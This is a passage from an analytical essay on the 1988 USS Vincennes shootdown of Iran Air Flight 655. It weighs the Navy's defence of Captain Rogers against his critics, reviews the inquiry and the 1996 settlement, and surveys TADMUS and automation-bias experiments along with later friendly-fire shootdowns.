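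Critics object that Rogers himself had closed much of the distance to the Iranian boats. The helicopter was back under the ship's protection well before Vincennes opened fire at 0643, and the fight then became a reason to suspect an aircraft from the nearest Iranian airfield. The pressure on Rogers is a weaker excuse for a hurried judgment because he helped create it. The record of how the fight began is also less exact than the record of the airliner's flight. It shows Vincennes going to battle stations at 0613 and heading for the place where the boats had fired on the helicopter, but the helicopter did not report the firing until 0615.

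**The aircraft had left a military airfield and was flying toward the ship.** Airliners also used the airfield, Bandar Abbas, so the departure point could not show which kind of aircraft this was. The heading could not show it either, because Vincennes was about a mile from the centerline of the airway to Dubai when it fired, and any airliner on that route would have flown almost straight toward the ship.

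Crowe answered that an attacker might use an airway as cover, and that airways lay over more than half of the Gulf. This is a good reason not to treat an aircraft's presence in an airway as proof of innocence, but also a reason to expect many innocent aircraft to fly toward warships.

**The aircraft sent no identifiable radar signals and did not answer.** Neither fact distinguished an attacker from an airliner, but the Pentagon's public case relied heavily on the unanswered warnings. The *Los Angeles Times* reported 12 warnings from Vincennes, while the investigators' chronology lists nine broadcasts on the emergency frequencies, one of them from Sides.

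Crowe estimated that the aircraft was closing at five to six miles a minute and that Rogers had less than five minutes to respond after he learned of it. He blamed geography, because even Aegis could not move the ship farther from an airfield, but Rogers could have moved it. The investigators put Vincennes at latitude 26°26' north at 0610. The position of the wreckage and the range at which the missiles hit indicate that the ship was about four miles farther north when it fired. At its final speed, the airliner would have taken nearly 40 seconds to cover four miles. The false reports of a descent reached Rogers in roughly the last half-minute before he turned the key.

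He might not have used the extra time well, and the anti-air warfare coordinator might still have pressed the wrong button. But he had so little time partly because of where the ship had gone.

Captain Rogers had to rely on his crew, because nobody can run a warship in battle while rechecking every figure. This is the hardest part of Crowe's case to dispute. Its weakness is that Rogers had also chosen the watch arrangement that removed a second check on the air-defense operators.

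The seventh item on Crowe's list was that Rogers could suspect an attack until somebody proved otherwise, and Crowe added that "the proof never came". This item determines how much weight the others carry. Once the captain may assume an attack, ambiguous signs are enough to sustain that assumption because they don't show that the aircraft is harmless.

The civil transponder code, the airway and the climb could not meet that standard, since an attacker could imitate all three. Fogarty therefore recommended that Washington tell Iran that US ships would regard any aircraft crossing the Gulf coast as a potential threat unless it flew above 25,000 feet, with an exception for helicopters and small aircraft that announced themselves by radio. Controllers had cleared Flight 655 to 14,000 feet for a trip of about half an hour, so the rule would have treated it as a potential threat for the whole flight.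 Crist rejected the recommendation because the US was already raising the matter through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation.

Waiting for proof of hostility is also dangerous, and a captain who demanded it would sooner or later lose a ship. USS Stark had not defended itself against the Iraqi aircraft that hit it in 1987, and 37 of its crew died. After that attack, the Navy told its commanders that they did not have to wait to be fired on before responding. The rules of engagement allowed Rogers to fire in response to hostile intent, but they could not specify how much evidence of it was enough.

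These premises make a reasonable case that at 0654 Rogers honestly and understandably believed his ship was in danger. They are a much weaker defense of his conduct in the preceding half-hour, when he took the ship into a fight beside a civil airway.

### The critics of Rogers

Rogers's critics focused on that half-hour, and they thought his behavior that morning was typical of him. Commander Carlson of Sides published his criticism in the September 1989 issue of the naval magazine *Proceedings*. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reported that other officers in the Gulf had nicknamed the ship "Robo Cruiser". Carlson had watched Vincennes for a month before the shootdown and thought restraint "was not her long suit". He also questioned why anyone would send an Aegis cruiser to shoot at small boats when cheaper ships were available.

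In a 1993 case study for the U.S. Naval Institute that relied heavily on Carlson, David Evans described one of the earlier incidents. In early June, Vincennes had followed an Iranian warship closely, with Sides under its control. The Iranians were nervous enough to fire warning shots at a civilian helicopter carrying an NBC television crew. Captain Hattan, who then commanded Sides, feared that Rogers would provoke the Iranian captain into doing something stupid, and urged headquarters in Bahrain to calm things down. Headquarters removed Sides from Rogers's control and ordered Vincennes to back off and watch.

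Rogers told the story differently in *Storm Center*, the 1992 book he wrote with his wife, Sharon. Evans remarked that Rogers appears in it as "the soul of caution". Carlson and Evans placed the incident on 2 June, when Rogers had barely begun his first patrol, but Rogers placed it on 14 June, during his second. The ships' logs and the messages from Bahrain could establish the date and whether Rogers was ordered to back off. The order matters more, because it would mean that his superiors also thought he was pushing too hard.

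Carlson knew the events unusually well, but he was not an impartial witness. He had been under Rogers's command on 3 July and had kept his own doubts about the threat to himself. Still, he was complaining about a pattern he said he had seen before the airliner took off, so his complaint can't be only hindsight about the shot.

Aggressiveness could explain why Captain Rogers chased the boats, but it does not explain why, with permission to fire at 20 miles, he waited until the aircraft was about half as far away. Fogarty cited the delay as evidence that Rogers understood how serious the decision was. Rogers may have been too eager to fight boats and fairly careful about shooting at an aircraft, and that eagerness could still have put him in a position where being careful was difficult.

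### Iranian waters and gaps in the inquiry

John Barry and Roger Charles made the most serious accusations in "Sea of Lies", a July 1992 *Newsweek* investigation. They claimed that Rogers was overeager for combat, started the fight with the gunboats and followed them into Iranian territorial waters. They also accused the US government of covering this up.

The claim about territorial waters is the best supported. The investigators' own figures allow a rough check. They put the wreckage 6.5 miles east of Hengam, an Iranian island, and Vincennes was about 8 miles south of the airliner when the first missile struck. The ship was therefore about

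√(6.5² + 8²) ≈ 10 miles

from the island. Iran claims a territorial sea of 12 miles. At 0610 the ship had been about 14 miles from Hengam, so it seems to have crossed the limit during the chase. The estimate could be off by a mile or so, since wreckage does not fall straight down.

In two of its radio warnings to the airliner, at 0649 and 0651, Vincennes said it was operating in international waters, which was probably untrue by 0651. Fogarty's executive summary gives the ship's position relative to the airway but does not mention Iranian waters, and he kept the words "international waters" in the improved warning he proposed.

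The ship's location matters for who was responsible for the fight, but it doesn't explain why a crew member reported that the climbing airliner was descending. It also does not show that Rogers fired first, a point on which *Newsweek* and the Navy directly contradict each other. Besides the helicopter crew's report, sailors on the bridge of Montgomery heard five detonations to the north just before Vincennes passed on the news. The Navy's evidence comes from its own people, though they were on two ships and a helicopter.

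The Navy also answered Carlson's question about using an Aegis cruiser. Crowe wrote that the gravest danger in the strait was the Silkworm, an Iranian anti-ship missile that could be launched from land on a few minutes' notice and arrive in seconds. No other American ship was as good at stopping it. This is a convincing reason to station Vincennes near the Strait of Hormuz, but it doesn't justify using the cruiser to chase gunboats there.

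The published report was too damaging to the Navy to be a cover-up of the crew's errors. It contradicted Crowe's first account and documented one mistake after another. John Buche, who worked on the case at the State Department, told ADST that it was more damning than the original version. The charge that the ship's location was omitted is narrower and stronger.

The inquiry was also less independent than it looked, because only people in the chain of command decided which questions the investigators would ask. Fogarty was Crist's director of policy and plans, and Crist's command was responsible for US forces in the Gulf, including the task force that had issued the "assumed enemy" order. Crowe then reviewed findings that contradicted his public statements. None of this shows that the three officers were dishonest, and Crist did order a correction to the task force's guidance.

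### Rochlin and Dotterway on the organization

Gene Rochlin, who studied organizations that run hazardous technology, was less interested in Rogers's character. His subtitle was "complex, large-scale military systems and the failure of control". On this approach, the important question is why the Navy's arrangements depended so much on a few operators getting a few numbers right.

Fogarty's opinions contain good evidence for this view. He wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were designed mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could reach farther and often react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. He found that ships in the Gulf had too little current information about civil flights. He also wanted crews to train with target drones that flew like airliners and sent civil codes while flying close to simulated attackers, which suggests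 that crews had not been doing this enough.

Les Aspin, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, similarly said that the Navy should not regard this engagement as exceptional, because swift decisions under stress without much practical experience were "what the Navy is all about".

However, an organizational explanation must also account for why other ships with the same orders and similar radios and schedules let airliners pass every day, as Sides did that same morning. The Navy's arrangements made an accident more likely, but it happened aboard Vincennes partly because of the gunfight, the rearranged watch and the stray transponder reply.

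Kristen Dotterway, a US Air Force captain, made the most detailed attempt to combine these causes in her 1992 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. She drew on the unclassified investigation, the transcripts of a Senate hearing and her own interviews with Rogers. She plotted the aircraft's altitude against range and against time, using both the ship's recorded data and the crew's recollections, and compared the two sets using correlation and regression. She then refined the set of recollections and compared it with the recorded data again.

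Her results supported Rogers's argument about track numbers and a second aircraft. He based it on how the Navy's data link and Aegis assigned numbers to tracks. The abstract that The Black Vault reprints is from her thesis, so he had made the argument by June 1992 at the latest.

The statistics give that conclusion little support. The crew's recollections of a diving aircraft could have come from reading a second aircraft's data, watching the airliner fall after impact or picking up figures from each other. A good fit between the remembered altitudes and another aircraft's flight path does not rule out the last two sources, and the fit can depend on which recollections are included. Dotterway also interviewed the person with the strongest interest in the result and used a version of the investigation that left out classified details.

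She used three models to analyze the causes. The first traces a sequence of events. The second describes how parts of an organization, such as its tasks, structure, people, technology and culture, affect each other. The third comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and identifies loops in which causes and effects reinforce or restrain one another.

Dotterway found that the most significant cause was the failure to tell two aircraft apart, which she attributed mainly to a lack of negative feedback. In a control system, negative feedback is a signal that counteracts an error, as when a thermostat turns off the heating because a room is too warm. On Vincennes, someone answering "it's climbing" after the first report of a descent would have provided it. She concluded that stress mattered less than the original investigators had thought.

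Her finding about feedback is more convincing than her finding about the second aircraft, and doesn't depend on it. Whatever first caused the false altitude, nobody corrected it, and the officer who suggested a commercial flight got only a raised hand in reply. But stress and a lack of feedback are compatible explanations, because people who are shouting, fighting with their consoles and watching gunboats are less likely to correct each other.

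Researchers were still discussing the second aircraft more than five years after the shootdown, when the Naval Postgraduate School article *The Vicennes incident* revisited the question under the subtitle "another player on the stage?".

### Whether the psychological label shifted attention

Some people in Washington suspected that talk of human error served to protect Aegis. When parts of Fogarty's findings leaked in August, a congressional aide told Time that the Navy had to protect the system because its carrier groups could not survive without it. Critics also complained that nobody had tested Aegis adequately and that it suited the open ocean better than the crowded Gulf.

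The official reviews do not fit that suspicion very well. Fogarty used "scenario fulfillment" once in his opinions, in parentheses, and Crowe did not use it at all in his endorsement. Both recommended changes to the displays. Crowe and Carlucci had visited a mock-up of the combat system at Wallops Island, Virginia, and thought a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. Crowe wanted the vital data on the large screen, so that the captain and his advisers would not have to keep looking back and forth. He also wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, which is compatible with his recommendation because equipment can work as intended and still suit the task badly.

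The psychological explanation influenced some of the remedies. Fogarty suggested that the Navy consider a psychological profile for people who worked with systems like Aegis. Crist wanted a stress management program and wrote that such ships required people of the "highest personal suitability". These proposals focused on finding or preparing the right operators, whereas a large screen that showed whether an aircraft was climbing would have helped any operator.

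Censorship may have done more than the label "scenario fulfillment" to shift attention from an error in the orders to a mental error. In a redacted release of the Department of Defense report, the censors removed only the names from Crist's discussion of scenario fulfillment, but they blanked out his order to correct the rule that labeled every track from Iran an assumed enemy. Carlucci had publicly defended the crew by citing the "assumed enemy" label as a reason why the F-14 error had not mattered. Readers of the redacted version could not see that Crist, the general in charge of the region, had found the rule faulty. The censors may simply have been protecting the criteria that ships used to identify aircraft.

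The inquiry's scope narrowed its conclusions more than anything else did. Fogarty focused the inquiry on what information Rogers had, whether it was valid and what else affected his decision. He did examine how the fight with the boats had begun, but he called the surface engagement effective and did not ask whether Rogers should have pursued it. Crowe noted that the inquiry had not focused on the policy of sending an Aegis cruiser into the strait either. With that scope, the inquiry would have ended with the crew's perceptions even if nobody had proposed a psychological term for them.

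### ICAO, Iran and the 1996 settlement

ICAO, which was outside the American chain of command, also examined the shootdown. Its council held an extraordinary session at Iran's request, and investigations and meetings continued for months. Buche, whose State Department bureau led the US response, told ADST that the United States planned to admit the mistake, express regret, offer compensation and avoid a formal condemnation. Officials especially wanted to prevent comparisons with Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which the Soviet Union had shot down in 1983. Iranian and Soviet diplomats were repeating American statements about that case back to US officials.

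In March 1989 the ICAO council adopted a compromise that "deeply deplored the tragic incident" but did not condemn the United States, because the council accepted that the shootdown had resulted from errors. The finding of human error therefore helped Washington abroad, even while Carlucci and Crowe played down the errors at home.

Iran did not accept that the shootdown was an excusable mistake. Its foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, told the UN Security Council that it was a criminal act and a massacre, and his government maintained that the Americans had at least been negligent. Vice President George H. W. Bush defended the ship's action before the council. According to Buche, Bush, who was running for president, replaced the State Department's draft with a speech written for American voters.

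Iran also took the case to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled it in 1996 before the court ruled on who was at fault. The United States expressed deep regret and, without accepting legal liability, agreed to pay $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the victims' families.

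## Experiments on whether people catch such errors

Admiral Crowe had asked for displays that showed whether an aircraft was climbing, and General Crist had asked for a stress management program. Neither offered evidence that his remedy would have changed what the crew did on 3 July. After the shootdown, the Office of Naval Research sponsored the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program, which developed and tested both kinds of remedy. Its researchers put naval officers in simulated combat information centers (CICs) and showed them aircraft whose intentions were unclear. During the same decade, psychologists working with NASA studied people who relied on automated aids that were sometimes wrong.

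### Climbs and descents in the simulator

The TADMUS researchers began by testing officers on the Navy's existing displays. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, reported that even experienced officers periodically lost their grasp of the situation in demanding missions close to shore. Several of the officers' errors resemble those aboard Vincennes. They forgot or mixed up track numbers, for example remembering 7003 as 7033. They confused ascending aircraft with descending ones, and approaching aircraft with departing ones. They also attributed one track's past actions to another.

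The researchers attributed these errors to the limits of short-term memory, and two other habits to bias. Some officers kept their initial judgment of a threat for a whole scenario, regardless of new information. Some judged a track by irrelevant information, such as old intelligence or the outcome of an unrelated event.

The tactical information coordinator's error therefore needs no unusual explanation, since experienced officers could mistake a climb for a descent, or the reverse, in a laboratory without the stress of combat. But Morrison and colleagues listed the errors without counting them, and did not report whether officers mistook climbs for descents more often than descents for climbs. More climbs mistaken for descents would suggest that officers erred because they expected an attack, while similar numbers of both errors would suggest ordinary forgetting.

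Another TADMUS analysis looked at how commanding officers and tactical action officers assessed situations. In 87 percent of information exchanges, they matched what they saw to something they had met before, and in 12 percent they built a story to explain it. This fit Klein's account of how experienced people make decisions, and the team made his theory central to the display it designed. The designers tried to give officers cues that were harder to misread and to let the officers do the reasoning.

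### A display of altitude over time

The prototype display used data that a ship's systems already held and replaced numbers with pictures where it could. One panel, the track profile, plotted a selected aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship. Each time an officer selected an aircraft, the panel replayed its past movements. It also marked the weapon ranges of the aircraft and the ship. Flight 655 would have appeared as a line that rose as the aircraft approached. On Vincennes, an officer had to remember an earlier altitude to see that the aircraft was climbing.

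Another panel listed the evidence for and against treating the aircraft as a threat, what remained unknown, and what an officer had to assume to accept the assessment. For Flight 655, such a list might have shown the Mode II report and the unanswered warnings as evidence of a threat, and the climb and the civil code as evidence against one. The designers wanted to keep contrary evidence visible so that officers would be less likely to cling to a first impression.

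The 1996 design put an arrow beside each altitude showing whether it was rising, steady or falling, much as Crowe had wanted. Small readouts for the most urgent tracks ran along the bottom of the screens and stayed there whatever the officer had selected. Those readouts could have helped Captain Rogers, who kept his display focused on the gunboats during the last minutes.

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version with eight expert command teams at a Navy laboratory in San Diego. Each team, built around a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, for 32 runs in all. The scenarios simulated peacekeeping missions in which many contacts appeared in a short time and several were hard to interpret. The researchers varied the order of the scenarios and displays so that practice would not favor one display.

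Five independent experts had decided which contacts were critical. With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of these contacts at the early and middle checks, though not at the late one. They were also significantly more likely to defend the ship in time against imminent threats. They exchanged less sensor data by voice and needed fewer clarifications about speed, altitude and transponder replies.

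The drop in spoken clarifications is the result most relevant to Vincennes. A captain who can see an altitude doesn't have to ask for it, so no one can misstate or mishear the answer. But only the commanding officer and the tactical action officer got the prototype. The tactical information coordinator would still have had his old readout and could have misread it. The display could have exposed his mistake only if one of the two officers looked at it in the last half-minute. Observers in San Diego found the officers attending to the prototype at 66 percent of their one-minute checks.

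It is less clear that the display would have saved an airliner. The published measures cover how quickly teams recognized threats and defended against them, but not how often teams fired at harmless aircraft. A team that defends itself sooner could also shoot at an airliner sooner. After using the evidence panel, the officers rated it highly as a way to avoid attacking friendly and neutral aircraft, but that was their opinion, not a measured result.

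The researchers also could not separate the effects of the individual panels. One panel in the version they tested showed how closely an aircraft matched a template for known threats. The officers disliked it, and the designers removed it. On 3 July, such a panel might have strengthened the case for an attack if someone had entered the Mode II report.

### Training officers to doubt a good story

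Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998) tried to improve how officers reasoned about the data they had. Their paper, *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, appeared in *Making Decisions Under Stress*, edited by Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas. They drew on interviews about nine incidents in which naval officers had to decide whether to engage a contact of unknown intent.

In one of these incidents, an aircraft flew low toward an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran and did not answer IFF queries, but it was slow. The officer in charge of air defense tried to explain how an attacker could be so slow. He reasoned that a pilot searching for the ship by eye would not fly in a straight line, as this one did, and that a pilot who already knew where the ship was would fly directly at it, but this one was slightly off. The ship also detected no signals from a pilot searching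 by radar. The only remaining explanation was that the pilot meant to fire blind, which the officer found implausible. He held his fire and illuminated the aircraft with fire-control radar, and the pilot switched on the transponder and gave a friendly reply.

The training taught officers to do this deliberately. They built a story around their assessment, tested it against the evidence, judged how many doubtful assumptions it needed, and made a plan in case it was wrong. To expose hidden assumptions, the instructor told them that an infallible crystal ball showed their conclusion was false, and asked how the evidence could still be true. Each time they found an explanation, the instructor ruled it out in the same way and asked for another. In this exercise, an officer on Vincennes who was told that the aircraft was not an F-14 would have had to think of another source for a Mode II reply.

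The instructors taught officers to act at once unless the ship could safely wait, a mistake would have serious consequences, and something about the situation was unusual. According to Cohen and colleagues, less experienced officers stopped thinking as soon as the ship came within the published range of a contact's weapons. More experienced officers gained time by asking at what range this enemy had fired in the past and what it would have to do before firing.

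The researchers ran two tests. In Newport, Rhode Island, 40 officers received 90 minutes of training, while a control group of 20 heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. Nearly all of these officers had served in a CIC. In Monterey, California, 35 officers received four hours of training over two sessions. About half were from the Navy, and there was no control group. All the officers worked alone through simulated scenarios that paused three times for written questions.

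| Measure | Newport, untrained | Newport, trained | Monterey, before | Monterey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conflicting evidence found per pause | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Explanations offered for that evidence per pause | 0.40 | 0.68 (not significant) | 2.57 | 3.25 |
| Possible intentions listed per pause | 3.3 | 3.6 (not significant) | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Officers with a contingency plan for engaging | 6% | 13% | not analyzed | not analyzed |
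| Agreement with an expert, in the one scenario that showed an effect | 43% | 77% | 60% | 81% (significant at one pause only) |

The officers clearly got better at finding evidence against an assessment. But they were asked to look for it, so the results don't show whether they would do so unprompted. The pauses also removed much of the time pressure. In Monterey, practice alone could account for some of the improvement.

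The gains in accuracy are less certain. In each test, training improved accuracy in only one of two scenarios, and the expert who set the standard had also designed the scenarios. Still, the Newport scenario that showed an effect is relevant to this case because it involved an aircraft that might have been on a rescue mission or using the rescue as cover for an attack. Untrained officers were more inclined to call it hostile, illuminate it with radar or send fighters toward it, while trained officers were more inclined to offer help with the rescue. The differences in action fell just short of statistical significance.

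Teaching officers to doubt their conclusions did not make them hesitant, judging by their own confidence ratings. In both tests, their confidence in their preferred assessment over the next best rose slightly, though neither rise was clearly significant. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, by Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, reports a separate test of an Army version of the training, in which officers did not lose confidence either.

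The method could also have made matters worse on Vincennes if someone had used only the first of its two steps. Officers learn to explain away conflicting evidence and then judge whether the explanation is believable. Rogers took the first step when he reasoned that an F-14 could approach with its radar off. If he had been told the correct altitude, he would have needed another assumption to explain the steady climb, but he was falsely told that the aircraft was descending. The published description of the scenarios does not suggest that trainees had to cope with a colleague who read out the wrong altitude, so the tests do not show whether the training helps when the evidence itself is false.

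### Training teams to correct themselves

A false report is easier to catch if somebody who has the right number speaks up. TADMUS researchers developed guided team self-correction, which they taught under the name Team Dimensional Training. Navy instructors usually debriefed exercises in chronological order. With the new method, team members recalled specific examples of their own good and bad teamwork, grouped under headings such as information exchange and communication, and agreed on what to change.

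In *Guided Team Self-Correction* (2008), Smith-Jentsch, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues compared the two kinds of debriefing among Navy command and control teams. In a study of 25 teams, those that used the new method developed a more accurate understanding of teamwork. In another study, of 13 teams, those that used it worked together better and achieved better results. These were trained military teams, which makes the evidence more relevant than most. But the studies measured teamwork in general, and a team can communicate well while passing on a number that one of its members has misread.

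Team self-correction is a reasonable way to encourage the negative feedback that Dotterway found missing on Vincennes, but it would work only if someone had looked at the altitude. The officer who did so on 3 July spoke up without such training, so the people who needed to change their behavior were those who heard him.

The researchers then planned to test the display and the training together. Eight teams were to have both, and eight were to have neither. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, described the experiment in 1999, when four teams had completed it. Each team had six members, including a captain, an anti-air warfare coordinator, a tactical information coordinator and an identification supervisor. The participants were students at the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School who had experience in a combat information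 center. They worked through four half-hour scenarios set in the Persian Gulf.

This experiment came closer to reproducing the Vincennes air-defense team than any other TADMUS experiment described here. A weakness of its design was that any improvement could have come from the display, the training or both. Five earlier teams had used the display alone, but mainly so that the researchers could refine their procedures.

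The best indication of what reached the fleet comes from the same paper, in which Johnston and colleagues report that a separate research program had refined Team Dimensional Training for instructors aboard ships. This suggests the Navy meant to use it at sea, but it doesn't show how many crews received it. The altitude display was still a laboratory system in 1999. It ran alongside the simulator without exchanging data with it, and role players had to smooth over any discrepancies.

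The full set of TADMUS courses would have taken about 12½ hours, so the researchers cut it to five and a half to fit the school's schedule. They kept decision making and teamwork, but stress management, the remedy Crist had asked for, was not among the priorities.

### When an automated aid is wrong

Research on automation bias started from a different kind of accident, in which a person follows a machine that is wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the term to people who rely too heavily on artificial intelligence. Psychologists divide the resulting errors into errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

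*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates performed a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

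The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka's discussion instead gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 percent, which would mean about 2.1 misses. The difference between the groups is large with either figure.

The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Overrating the aid does not explain this, because on average the students thought its instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both types.

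Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An aid that is usually right can improve overall performance even when it causes some new errors.

Professional pilots are more comparable to a ship's crew than undergraduates with a joystick are, and they made similar errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew scenarios in which they could make both types of error. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of group, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may be more likely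 to feel accountable in the first place.

When the pilots explained their decisions afterward, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This is the closest experimental parallel to the testimony from Vincennes, where people remembered a dive that the tapes do not show. It is a reason to be cautious about the crew's recollections, including their memories of when they first heard of a descent. It cannot show that an expectation changed what anyone read on a console at the time, because the pilots gave their accounts after the flight.

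### Whether a second person helps

Most warships and airliners have more than one person watching. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka (2000) linked automation bias to a general human tendency to avoid mental effort and asked whether having more than one person monitoring would reduce the bias.

The NASA report describes an experiment on this with 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. They did the same flying task with the same kind of aid, which again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties.

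The second person made no significant difference to either type of error. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 percent. If two people each missed 31 percent independently, both would miss

0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percent of the events, which is 0.6 out of six. An improvement of that size should have been visible in an experiment with 48 crews of each kind. The pairs evidently did not watch independently. They shared one screen and one aid, and each may have left some of the watching to the other.

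A companion study at NASA found that automation bias persisted among professional pilots in two-person crews. It did not test pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether crews make fewer of these errors than individuals. A null result from students also does not rule out a small benefit from working in pairs.

The result is relevant to Vincennes because it concerns whether adding people to a room helps catch errors. Unlike the student copilots, the anti-air warfare coordinator and the force air-warfare officer had their own consoles, so they had a better chance of checking the information independently. But one was struggling to authorize a missile and the other was on the radio to Rear Admiral Less. The copilots also had another task, and the experiment did not test whether a second person with nothing else to do would catch more errors, though that is quite possible.

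### When the machine is right

Most automation-bias experiments cannot explain the report of a descent, because they study people who trust a machine that is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn's survey experiment, in which people in several countries identified aircraft with advice from an AI, also concerns how far people rely on a machine's recommendation. On 3 July, Aegis had the correct altitude. If the force air-warfare officer had relied on it instead of his colleagues, he would have told Rogers that the aircraft was climbing.

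The identification supervisor's mistake over the Mode II code resembles an error of commission, except that the equipment had given him no instruction and the code was probably genuine.

The experiments apply better to the force air-warfare officer if the tactical information coordinator is treated as the automated aid. The coordinator had been reliable for most of the flight, and the officer passed on his false report without checking the readout in front of him. Skitka's students similarly followed the aid even though they had reliable gauges on the same screen. People probably rely on a dependable colleague as they do on a dependable machine, but these experiments did not test that. A shouting colleague may be harder to ignore than a line of text, and the officer had to watch the readout for several seconds to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, while a student only had to glance at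 a gauge.

The comparison casts doubt on Crowe's proposal that a senior officer confirm important late reports. In the experiment with pairs, Skitka also told some students that they could check the aid, told others that they must, and taught a third group about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Neither the order to check nor the on-screen reminder had a significant effect. Only the students taught about the errors followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 out of six, against 3.84 for those told only that they could check. None of the training reduced errors of omission.

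Crowe's rule might work better than the students' instructions did, because it was narrower than an order to check everything and it assigned the checking to a particular officer. A navy that adopted it would still have to train officers to follow it under pressure, because even the students who had learned which mistake to avoid, and who faced no danger, followed the aid's wrong instructions 43 percent of the time.

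## Later shootdowns and the argument about human review of weapons

Skitka's students were in no danger when they followed wrong instructions, but military crews have made comparable mistakes when they expected an attack at any moment. Four episodes since 1988 are similar enough to the loss of Flight 655 to compare with it. US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. An Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. In December 2024 USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as Vincennes, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026.

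| Case | What the system showed | What the operators expected | Who could have checked | What the official inquiry found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civil code, plus a stray military code on a separate readout | An Iranian air attack during a gunfight | Two officers with their own consoles, the captain, USS Sides | Errors by a crew under stress; the captain acted prudently on what he heard |
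| Patriot, 2003 | Friendly aircraft, wrongly classified as missiles | Mainly ballistic missiles | Battalion headquarters, over a sometimes weak connection | Poor IFF, poor sharing of data, and a largely automatic way of operating that did not suit the conditions |
| Flight 752, 2020 | An aircraft on a false bearing, from a misaligned radar | American retaliation | A coordination center that never received the operator's message | Misalignment, misidentification and firing without permission |
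| Gettysburg, 2024 | "Unknown" aircraft, taken for anti-ship missiles, while IFF was faulty | Houthi missiles and drones, with all friendly aircraft already back | The ship's own team, the carrier's staff | The captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent"; people at several levels could have prevented it |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Not public | Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones | Not public | No published inquiry; US Central Command attributed the losses to mistaken Kuwaiti fire |

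### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based system that can shoot down missiles and aircraft. Its computers classify what the radar detects and, according to MIT Technology Review, show operators the results as icons on a screen. In 2003 the system classified one friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and another as a ballistic missile. Patriot batteries fired at both, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the losses and published a short summary of its classified report.

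These batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no general air-defense mission. A crew had no reason to shoot at an aircraft until the system classified it as a missile. Once it did, the rules favored firing, so the classification largely determined the decision. US Central Command found that the crew that hit the British Tornado jet had fired "in perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report.

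Central Command and, eventually, the British blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* also cites an unofficial account that blamed Patriot for misidentifying the jet. The explanations are compatible. A working transponder might have corrected a false classification, but a silent one would not by itself have caused Patriot to classify an aircraft as a missile. The Defense Science Board found that the military IFF mode in use, Mode IV, had "performed very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many earlier training exercises.

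The board also wrote that the operators "were trained to trust the system's software", an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles. Suppose a classifier caught every real missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms and nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. Operators trained to trust the software would have little reason to suspect that so many were false.

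They were also out of practice at judging for themselves. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that some of the skills needed to keep track of other aircraft had atrophied because training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

### Flight 752

In their final report on Flight 752, published in March 2021, Iran's accident investigators said the missile unit's crew had failed to realign the radar after the unit moved, so the radar's bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from Tehran, but to the operator it seemed to be approaching the city. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was waiting for a response.

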